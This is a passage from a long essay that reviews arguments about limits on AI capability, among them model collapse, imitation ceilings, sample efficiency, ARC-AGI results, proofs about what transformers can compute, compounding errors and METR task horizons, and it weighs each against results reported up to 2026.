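This prevents runaway collapse but not all of the harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed in a similar mathematical setting that if a fixed share of the data, even a small one, is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops helping, because the flaws in that share do not average out. The result assumes that the synthetic data is unfiltered. Developers usually filter it, and a filter can add information that the generating model lacked. If a model writes a hundred solutions to a problem and a program keeps the three that pass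 the tests, those three are better than the model's typical output.

Trinity Large did not collapse, even though almost half its training data was synthetic. Shumailov and colleagues' finding of model collapse holds for the procedure they tested, but it does not apply to synthetic data in general.

### Whether imitation limits ability

A different argument holds that a model trained to predict what people write can at best write as well as they do, because it is rewarded for matching them. This limit would apply even if human text were unlimited. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a careful version of the claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that imitating humans can reproduce many abilities to a competent level but probably cannot, by itself, produce superhuman intelligence across many important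 topics. They pointed out that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are not in the existing data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued against the premise two years earlier in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. His example is a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The page's writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the page token by token sees the product first and has to factor it, which can be far harder. Much ordinary text has this form. A scientist writes down the result of an experiment after watching it happen, but a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. Predicting a writer can therefore take more ability than the writer has, so the training task is not capped at the human level.

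Yudkowsky conceded that no GPT would factor large numbers this way. The example shows that the task leaves room for superhuman ability, but not that training will produce it. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce human mistakes when it continued a text in the most natural way, so its normal output would hide any greater ability. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever suggested getting around this by asking such a model what a person wiser and more capable than anyone alive would do.

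The 2026 results in mathematics settle part of the dispute. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. The human contribution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

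Another case from October is clearer. Theorists had long assumed that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) disproved this and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In the same month, OpenAI posted solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). Humans had not solved these problems, so the model could not have copied the answers from its training text.

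OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about how they trained these models, so it is hard to say how much of this came from imitation. Both companies very probably combined pre-training with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, as most developers now do. The Navier–Stokes result also relied on a great deal of computation at answering time. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, shows how far a checker can extend human examples. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, and reinforcement learning then generated 100 million more.

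The broad claim that a model trained on human text cannot surpass people is therefore false in mathematics. Silver and Sutton's narrower claim about imitation alone remains untested, because no leading developer now stops at pre-training. If it is true, developers have bypassed the limit as AlphaGo's developers did, by training systems first on human examples and then on the checked results of the systems' own attempts.

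## How much experience a system needs to learn

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives developers an unlimited supply of training data, but a model learns little from each attempt. Critics of deep learning had long made the broader point that machines appear to have far lower sample efficiency than people, meaning that they learn less from a given amount of data or experience. A person can pick up a video game in an afternoon, while early deep-learning systems needed weeks of continuous play. In its strong form, the argument is an upper bound on AI, holding that machines cannot match people across everything people learn because experience is limited and machines learn too little from each piece of it. This assumes that nothing a system has learned elsewhere can replace practice at the task itself.

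### Atari games

The best-known comparison, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), is between DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, and a professional gamer who practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 924 hours of play, or almost 500 times as much as the gamer. In the game Frostbite it still scored less than 10% of the human level. A later variant reached about 46% after 231 hours and 19% after 116 hours. After two hours it was below 3.5%, while random play gets about 1.5%. Lake and colleagues suggested that DQN may learn in a very different way from people, which does not imply a limit on the score it could reach.

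The gap in playing time closed within about five years. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of how a game works and uses it to try out moves before making them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, EfficientZero had a mean of 1.90 and a median of 1.16 across 26 games after two hours of play on each. DQN had needed 500 times as much play to reach a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96. Later systems such as EfficientZero V2 (2024) raised the mean with the same two hours of play.

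AI researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) estimated that it would be 6.6 years before a system could beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Four and a half years after the survey appeared, EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of 26 games, but it had two hours of practice and the human score came from a player more experienced than a novice.

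Comparing hours of play leaves out the gamer's earlier experience and EfficientZero's computation. The gamer had decades of practice at seeing and moving, knew what a ladder or a ball was, and had probably played some of the games before, while EfficientZero started with random weights and had to learn to see. But EfficientZero trained on each recorded moment many times and planned by simulating many more. A few games with very large scores also raised its mean considerably, and it scored lower than the gamer in 12 of the 26 games.

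### Words heard and words read

Children learn their first language from 100 million words or fewer. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words at 0.8 words per token. That is 290,000 times as many words as a child who has heard 100 million, and nearly 3 million times as many as a child who has heard 10 million.

A child and Qwen3 learn different things, however. A child learns one or two languages while seeing and handling the things that people talk about, and can ask questions. Qwen3's data covered far more languages and specialist knowledge than any one person learns. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would finish about 7 billion words in 80 years, so reading the dataset would take about 4,000 such lifetimes. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much of that text a model needs to learn what a child learns.

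The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests this more directly. Participants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. They may go through the text ten times and, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, use as much computation as they like. The first round drew more than 30 entries, and the best outscored leading large models of the time on tests of grammar, language understanding and linguistic generalisation. Extra passes over the data and new training techniques helped most, while ordering the material from simple to complex, to imitate childhood, helped less.

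According to The Transmitter, results from the first two rounds of the BabyLM Challenge suggest that some ideas from human language learning help, and that recombining the data in new ways can partly make up for having little of it. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and that changes which words it hides as training goes on. The organisers ranked likeness to human learners separately. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) still describes the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for 2026.

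These results suggest that a model can learn much of a language's grammar from roughly the amount of text a child hears. The trillions of other words that large models train on add mostly knowledge, since 100 million words of speech and children's stories contain little chemistry or case law.

### Puzzles designed to be new

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the task was. Under this definition, a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because with enough data a developer can train a system to do well at a known task. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic notions such as objects and counting. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the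 tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of legal actions, with no rules and no stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need the first time they play. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

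ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score in its ARC-AGI-1 contest rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. ARC Prize found that the best entry in its 2025 contest solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a task. These contests limit the computation each entry can use. The late-2026 scores for commercial models come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Earlier best | Best by late 2026 | What some scores cost |
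|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% (2024 contest) | 98.5% (several models) | $0.67 for 44%, with a small model trained from scratch |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | $0.20 a task for 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% (March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $18,817 for 99.9%, with GPT-6 Astra |

The 2026 contest winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize describes its tests as fully solvable by people, meaning that some people solved each puzzle, but the average person does worse. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles.

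ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about six months. When Chollet (2026) introduced it, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often understood what a single action did but built a false picture of the whole game from it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Part of the problem was memory, because ARC Prize's standard set-up passes on only the notes a model writes down. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI tripled the score by keeping the model's earlier reasoning available between moves and condensing long sessions. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Chollet accepted this. He considered general settings that any customer can use to be fair,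 but not software written for the benchmark.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to go on separating people from AI even after models could finish the games, but this forecast about sample efficiency failed in less than six months.

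The gap in cost has not closed in the same way. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. At those rates, the $18,817 spent on Astra's run would have paid people for roughly a thousand completed games, many times the number in the test.

Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize is developing a fourth version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

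### One bit per attempt

A more recent version of the argument concerns how developers train reasoning models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord bases the argument on how much information a model receives for each token it processes.

In pre-training the model sees the right token after every prediction. Choosing one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most the model can learn from it. Later in training most tokens are easy to predict, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single result. If it passes with probability p, the result carries

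H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when p is one half, and only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds one time in a hundred. Dividing by the length of the attempt gives the rates below.

| Training signal | Tokens per result | Most the model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, later | 1 | About 3 bits |
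| Reinforcement learning, long reasoning | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, tasks of an hour or more | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

The 10,000-token figure is close to what DeepSeek's first reasoning model used on hard competition problems, and the 1-million-token figure is Ord's guess for the tasks METR uses to test agents. The values in the last two rows are about 30,000 and 3 million times lower than the value for late pre-training, and longer tasks would widen the gap.

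Ord pointed out several weaknesses in his argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less than that from pre-training. Graded rewards could deliver more than one bit. A bit about whether a solution worked is also usually more useful than a bit about how someone phrased a hasty online comment. Ord therefore expected reinforcement learning to make models very good at the tasks developers choose, but with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each bigger round of pre-training.

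The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale, allows a rough test. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 scored 138 almost two years later, in line with the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released five months before GPT-4.5, scored within a point of it. Since then the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, a rate Epoch AI's dashboard still showed in November 2026. Reinforcement learning thus came with much faster progress despite its low information rate. Ord knew this when he wrote, since most of the early gains had already happened, but progress didn't slow afterwards either. The best score rose from 150 in October 2025 to 162 in June 2026, though each estimate is uncertain by three or four points.

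The index is weaker evidence against Ord's prediction about breadth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. All three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It consists of unusual machine-learning tasks and allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also warns that reasoning models use both more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so the index cannot separate the effects of the two.

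In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at answering time takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He expected such increases to become impractical soon, so most further gains would come from longer and more expensive answers. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), argued that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly and that his estimate rests on limited data.

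### What counts as one sample

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling shows how little information reinforcement learning needs to deliver. If each of its roughly 30 million attempts produced one pass-or-fail result, they carried at most 30 million bits, or about 4 megabytes. Its 45 trillion tokens of pre-training data, at 3 bits each, come to about 17 terabytes. The 4 megabytes may matter because pre-training has already given the model most of the skills it needs, so a few bits are enough to make it use the right ones. A system that had to learn mathematics from pass-or-fail results alone would probably fail.

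Models also learn from the text in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that learns each new game this way. It tries short sequences of actions and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card. Its only experience of each game came from its own actions there, but the underlying model had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

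Whether machines need more experience than people depends on whether the count includes what they learned before the task. GPT-6 Astra needs about half as many actions as a typical person in an ARC-AGI-3 game, counting from the first move. But a model like it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. The Atari gamer's two hours of practice likewise leave out a whole childhood of earlier experience.

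Removing pre-training brings back the old gap. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a larger network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. This is progress, but the best pre-trained model scored 95.8%. The original observation is still largely true of systems trained from scratch. Developers got around it by providing the experience once, in pre-training, and reusing it for every later task and every copy of the model.

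Poor sample efficiency by itself only delays progress. If one method needs k times more computation than another for the same result, its curve of performance against the logarithm of computation moves to the right by log k and keeps its slope. The delay is ln(k)/g, where g is the continuous growth rate of computation. For k = 10,000, this is 5.7 years if computation grows fivefold a year, but only 16 months at the mid-2025 pace, when developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. Ord's second estimate is more serious because it concerns the slope, where each further gain takes a larger multiple of computation. Even so, performance reaches a ceiling only when money or chips run out.

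The need for experience sets a firm limit on learning only when nobody can speed that experience up or gather it in parallel. An Atari game can run faster than real time on thousands of machines, and a program can check a proof in seconds. Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman on month-long projects, where a model might get one bit of feedback a month. Developers could run a thousand such projects at once and collect a thousand bits, but the model could not learn from them and try again until the month was over. For drug trials or a company's yearly results, the wait is longer and fewer attempts can run in parallel. In those areas the old argument about sample efficiency may still hold, unless what models learn elsewhere carries over as well as it did to the games.

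## Proofs about what neural networks can compute

Several proofs about the limits of neural network designs are correct and still stand, but most of the forecasts that people drew from them failed. Each proof covered one design or one way of using it, and developers could change both. Such a proof looks like a firmer limit than a shortage of chips, text or experience, because developers can try to get more of those, while no amount of training helps if the design cannot represent the answer.

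### One layer and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what such machines could not do. The standard illustration is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

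| x₁, x₂ | Exclusive-or | What a single unit needs | Unit A: x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | Unit B: x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The top row requires t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the bottom row, so no choice of weights works. A second layer solves the problem. Units A and B receive the inputs, and an output unit that fires when A − B exceeds 0.5 gives the right answer in every row.

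The more elaborate machines in *Perceptrons* had a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the inputs, and one trained unit that weighed the detectors' outputs. Minsky and Papert asked how many inputs a detector must be connected to for the machine to compute parity, which extends exclusive-or to n inputs by testing whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

Suppose each detector takes at most k of the n inputs. Parity depends only on m, the number of inputs that are 1. If some set of weights computes parity, averaging it over every reordering of the inputs gives another set that does, and its weighted sum depends only on m. That sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be above the threshold when m is odd and below it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross the threshold at most k times, so k must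 be at least n, and at least one detector must take the entire input. Minsky and Papert also proved that to determine whether a figure is connected, the machine needs detectors that take more and more inputs as the image grows.

Minsky and Papert did not claim that networks with more layers were equally limited. As they mention in their book, researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, but nobody had a good way to train the intermediate layers. They offered the opinion that extending their machines to many layers would prove sterile, and called for research to confirm or reject it. In a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about one type of network with an intermediate layer, but that they believed it could do little more than a simple perceptron.

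That belief was a forecast, and it failed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through a network to adjust every layer, and trained small networks to compute exclusive-or and parity. Minsky and Papert were still sceptical in 1988 and predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would not scale up. Every leading language model is now a network of many layers trained by gradient descent.

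Many people blame *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s, while Minsky and Papert blamed the lack of a training method. Either way, readers who gave up on neural networks because of the book's theorem were applying it to machines it did not cover. The theorem remains true. A machine that decides only by adding up weighted outputs from local detectors cannot compute parity, and developers got around this limit by adding trainable layers.

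### What a transformer can do in one pass

Modern language models are transformers, which produce each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, every position gathers information from other positions at the same time, an operation called attention. A longer input therefore gets more parallel work but no more successive steps. This is a problem for tasks in which every step needs the result of the one before, such as following a long chain of directions.

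*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) turned this intuition into a proof, again using parity. The strongest version covers hard attention, in which each attention head uses only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that in any such transformer, a small share of the input bits can be fixed so that they draw the attention in every layer. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length of the input, so in a long enough input some remaining bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the answer must be wrong for one of the two inputs. Hahn proved that these transformers also fail at checking whether the brackets in a string match.

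Trained models use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. For soft attention, Hahn had to assume that the network's functions are smooth. The assumption matters because David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a soft-attention transformer in 2022 that computes parity perfectly. Hahn did not forecast that transformers would fail at language. They already worked well, so Hahn suggested that models too weak for the formal grammars of theoretical linguistics may still approximate natural language well.

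In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal summarise a more general limit, that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and with gates that can take a majority vote, where the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. Parity is in TC⁰, so this limit does not rule it out.

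Directed connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a driver can get from A to B on a map of one-way streets, probably lies outside TC⁰. Computer scientists believe that TC⁰ does not contain every problem in the class NL, but nobody has proved it. Directed connectivity is one of the hardest problems in NL, so it lies outside TC⁰ if they are right. This result is a conditional lower bound, a proof that a problem needs a certain amount of computation if some unproved assumption is true. The assumption here is separate from the one about 3-SAT that Anthropic and OpenAI disproved in October 2026.

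The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't give the problem size at which a real model fails. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 test in which OpenAI's model had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. In one lookup task, each answer points to the next entry, and Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links. The earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 63% on this task. Astra did much worse on puzzles that need a long search, scoring 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle.

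The testers estimated that Astra, answering at once, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Their median forecast from data up to April 2026 had been about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough, because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks. To get a sensible curve, the testers added ten hypothetical benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them. Without these, the estimate for short answers was two and a half hours. Developers have evidently been far from the theoretical limit of a single pass, so the theorem was a poor guide to how quickly models would improve within that limit.

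### How written steps lift the limit

A model that writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, makes a new pass through its layers for every token, and each pass can read everything written so far. The text serves as memory, and the number of layers no longer fixes the number of successive steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can apply up to a million layers in sequence.

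Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much computational power a transformer gains by writing intermediate tokens. In their construction, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. To write the next step, the transformer looks up the earlier tokens that hold the contents of the machine's memory. It can therefore carry out t steps of computation by writing t tokens. The table gives the added power for an input of n tokens.

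| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Directed connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ does not contain NL |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) | No, if L is smaller than NL |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and possibly more | Not established |
| About n² | More again, including linear-time algorithms on ordinary computers | Yes |
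| Any power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) | Yes |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, so a transformer can imitate one by writing down the state after each symbol. Connectivity, which means whether one point in a network can be reached from another, needs a longer chain. For a street map that takes 1,000 tokens to describe, a chain of n² steps would have a million steps, ignoring constant factors. Merrill and Sabharwal expected that running a large model for very long polynomial chains would usually be impractical.

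The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and they assume a slightly modified transformer. But they remove the reason to treat the single-pass limit as a ceiling on AI. Companies built reasoning models around written steps from 2024 onwards, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists further proofs that written steps let shallow networks solve problems that would otherwise need many more layers. If its assumption is true, the theorem still shows that some problems cannot be solved in a single pass at every size, so solving them takes more tokens and time.

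### The compounding-error argument

Writing more steps creates more chances to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks from 2023 that this dooms models that write one token at a time. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and n = 500, this probability is 0.66%. Even at 69 tokens, about 55 words, the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

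The algebra is right, but it requires e to be constant, errors to be independent, and no error to be reversible. The last of these matters most. If the model or a checker catches and repairs a fraction r of the errors, the formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With r = 0.99, the same 500-token answer is correct 95% of the time. Developers have several ways to raise r. A reasoning model can backtrack from a contradiction, an agent writing software can run the tests and read the error messages, and a program can reject an invalid step in a proof.

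Even if a model repairs most of its errors, its chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the task. With an error rate of e = 0.01 per token and a repair rate of r = 0.99, the chance of success drops below half after about 7,000 tokens. To succeed half the time on a task of a million tokens, a model needs an unrepaired error rate below about 7 in 10 million. Models can therefore handle longer tasks equally reliably only if their unrepaired error rate falls in proportion to task length.

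### How long a task AI can complete

The best evidence on whether they do comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts success half the time. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

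GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Unrepaired errors must have become rarer at a similar pace. LeCun argued that they could not, so his argument failed as a forecast.

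METR's data are also evidence against the assumption that errors occur at random. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. Most failures therefore came from something about the task that the model could not do, rather than from random errors somewhere in a long sequence.

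The trend in task length is more reliable than any single value. Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6 has a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older test suite had few long tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The new suite has longer tasks, but the times humans need for them are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the earlier results, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

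Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

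Horizons are much shorter when measured on work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on real tasks and a stricter standard of 80% success. According to Faisal's summary, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

Models also do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. The repair formula would predict this, since an error that nobody can detect is hard to fix, though real work also differs from METR's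 tasks in other ways. Even so, with a 1% error rate and no repair, LeCun's formula puts the 80% mark at 22 tokens, and a task that takes a person nine minutes usually needs far more.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested whether transformers could reason through many steps. They used three tasks of adjustable difficulty: multiplying numbers with more and more digits, logic grid puzzles (working out who lives in which house from a list of clues), and an optimisation problem. They represented each task as a graph of intermediate results to count how many steps depended on earlier ones.

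GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, 4% with four digits and none with five. Its accuracy fell as the computation graphs became deeper, as Merrill and Sabharwal also note. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, after which it was almost perfect on sizes it had seen and failed almost completely on larger ones. They concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations from their training instead of learning the general procedure. They also proved a version of the compounding-error argument, showing that if every step has some minimum chance of error, the chance of failure approaches certainty as the problem grows.

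Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the single-pass theorem did not rule it out. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a model about a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written steps. They first trained it with the steps written out, then removed them a few at a time. The failure in *Faith and Fate* was therefore due to how the models were trained, not to a limit on what a transformer can compute.

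Models have also improved at logic grid puzzles, though they are still far from solving them reliably without written steps. In the September 2026 test of immediate answers, GPT-6 Astra solved 35% of a collection of these puzzles, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and, in River Crossing, getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat under rules about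 who may be left together.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved most Tower of Hanoi problems with up to seven disks but none with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. Accuracy also collapsed in the other puzzles, and giving the models the solution procedure barely helped. In River Crossing, Claude often went wrong after about four moves, although it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse as evidence that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

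Critics replied within days. A comment by Alex Lawsen, which credited an Anthropic model as co-author, argued that the test partly measured how much a model could write. Models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, that allows some 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The limit therefore explains the failures on the largest problems but not the failure at ten disks. Lawsen later called the comment a joke and acknowledged mistakes in its calculations, but it correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple team had scored models as failing these impossible problems, which invalidates that part of the data.

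The comment also reported that models solved the 15-disk problem when asked for a program that prints the moves, which takes a few thousand tokens instead of the hundreds of thousands needed to write out all 32,767 moves. Zhao Song and colleagues later gave reasoning models a Python interpreter and a place to store notes, and found that they then outperformed models without reasoning at every level of difficulty. These results don't show whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself, but they do show that failing to list the moves is weak evidence that a model doesn't know how to solve the puzzle.

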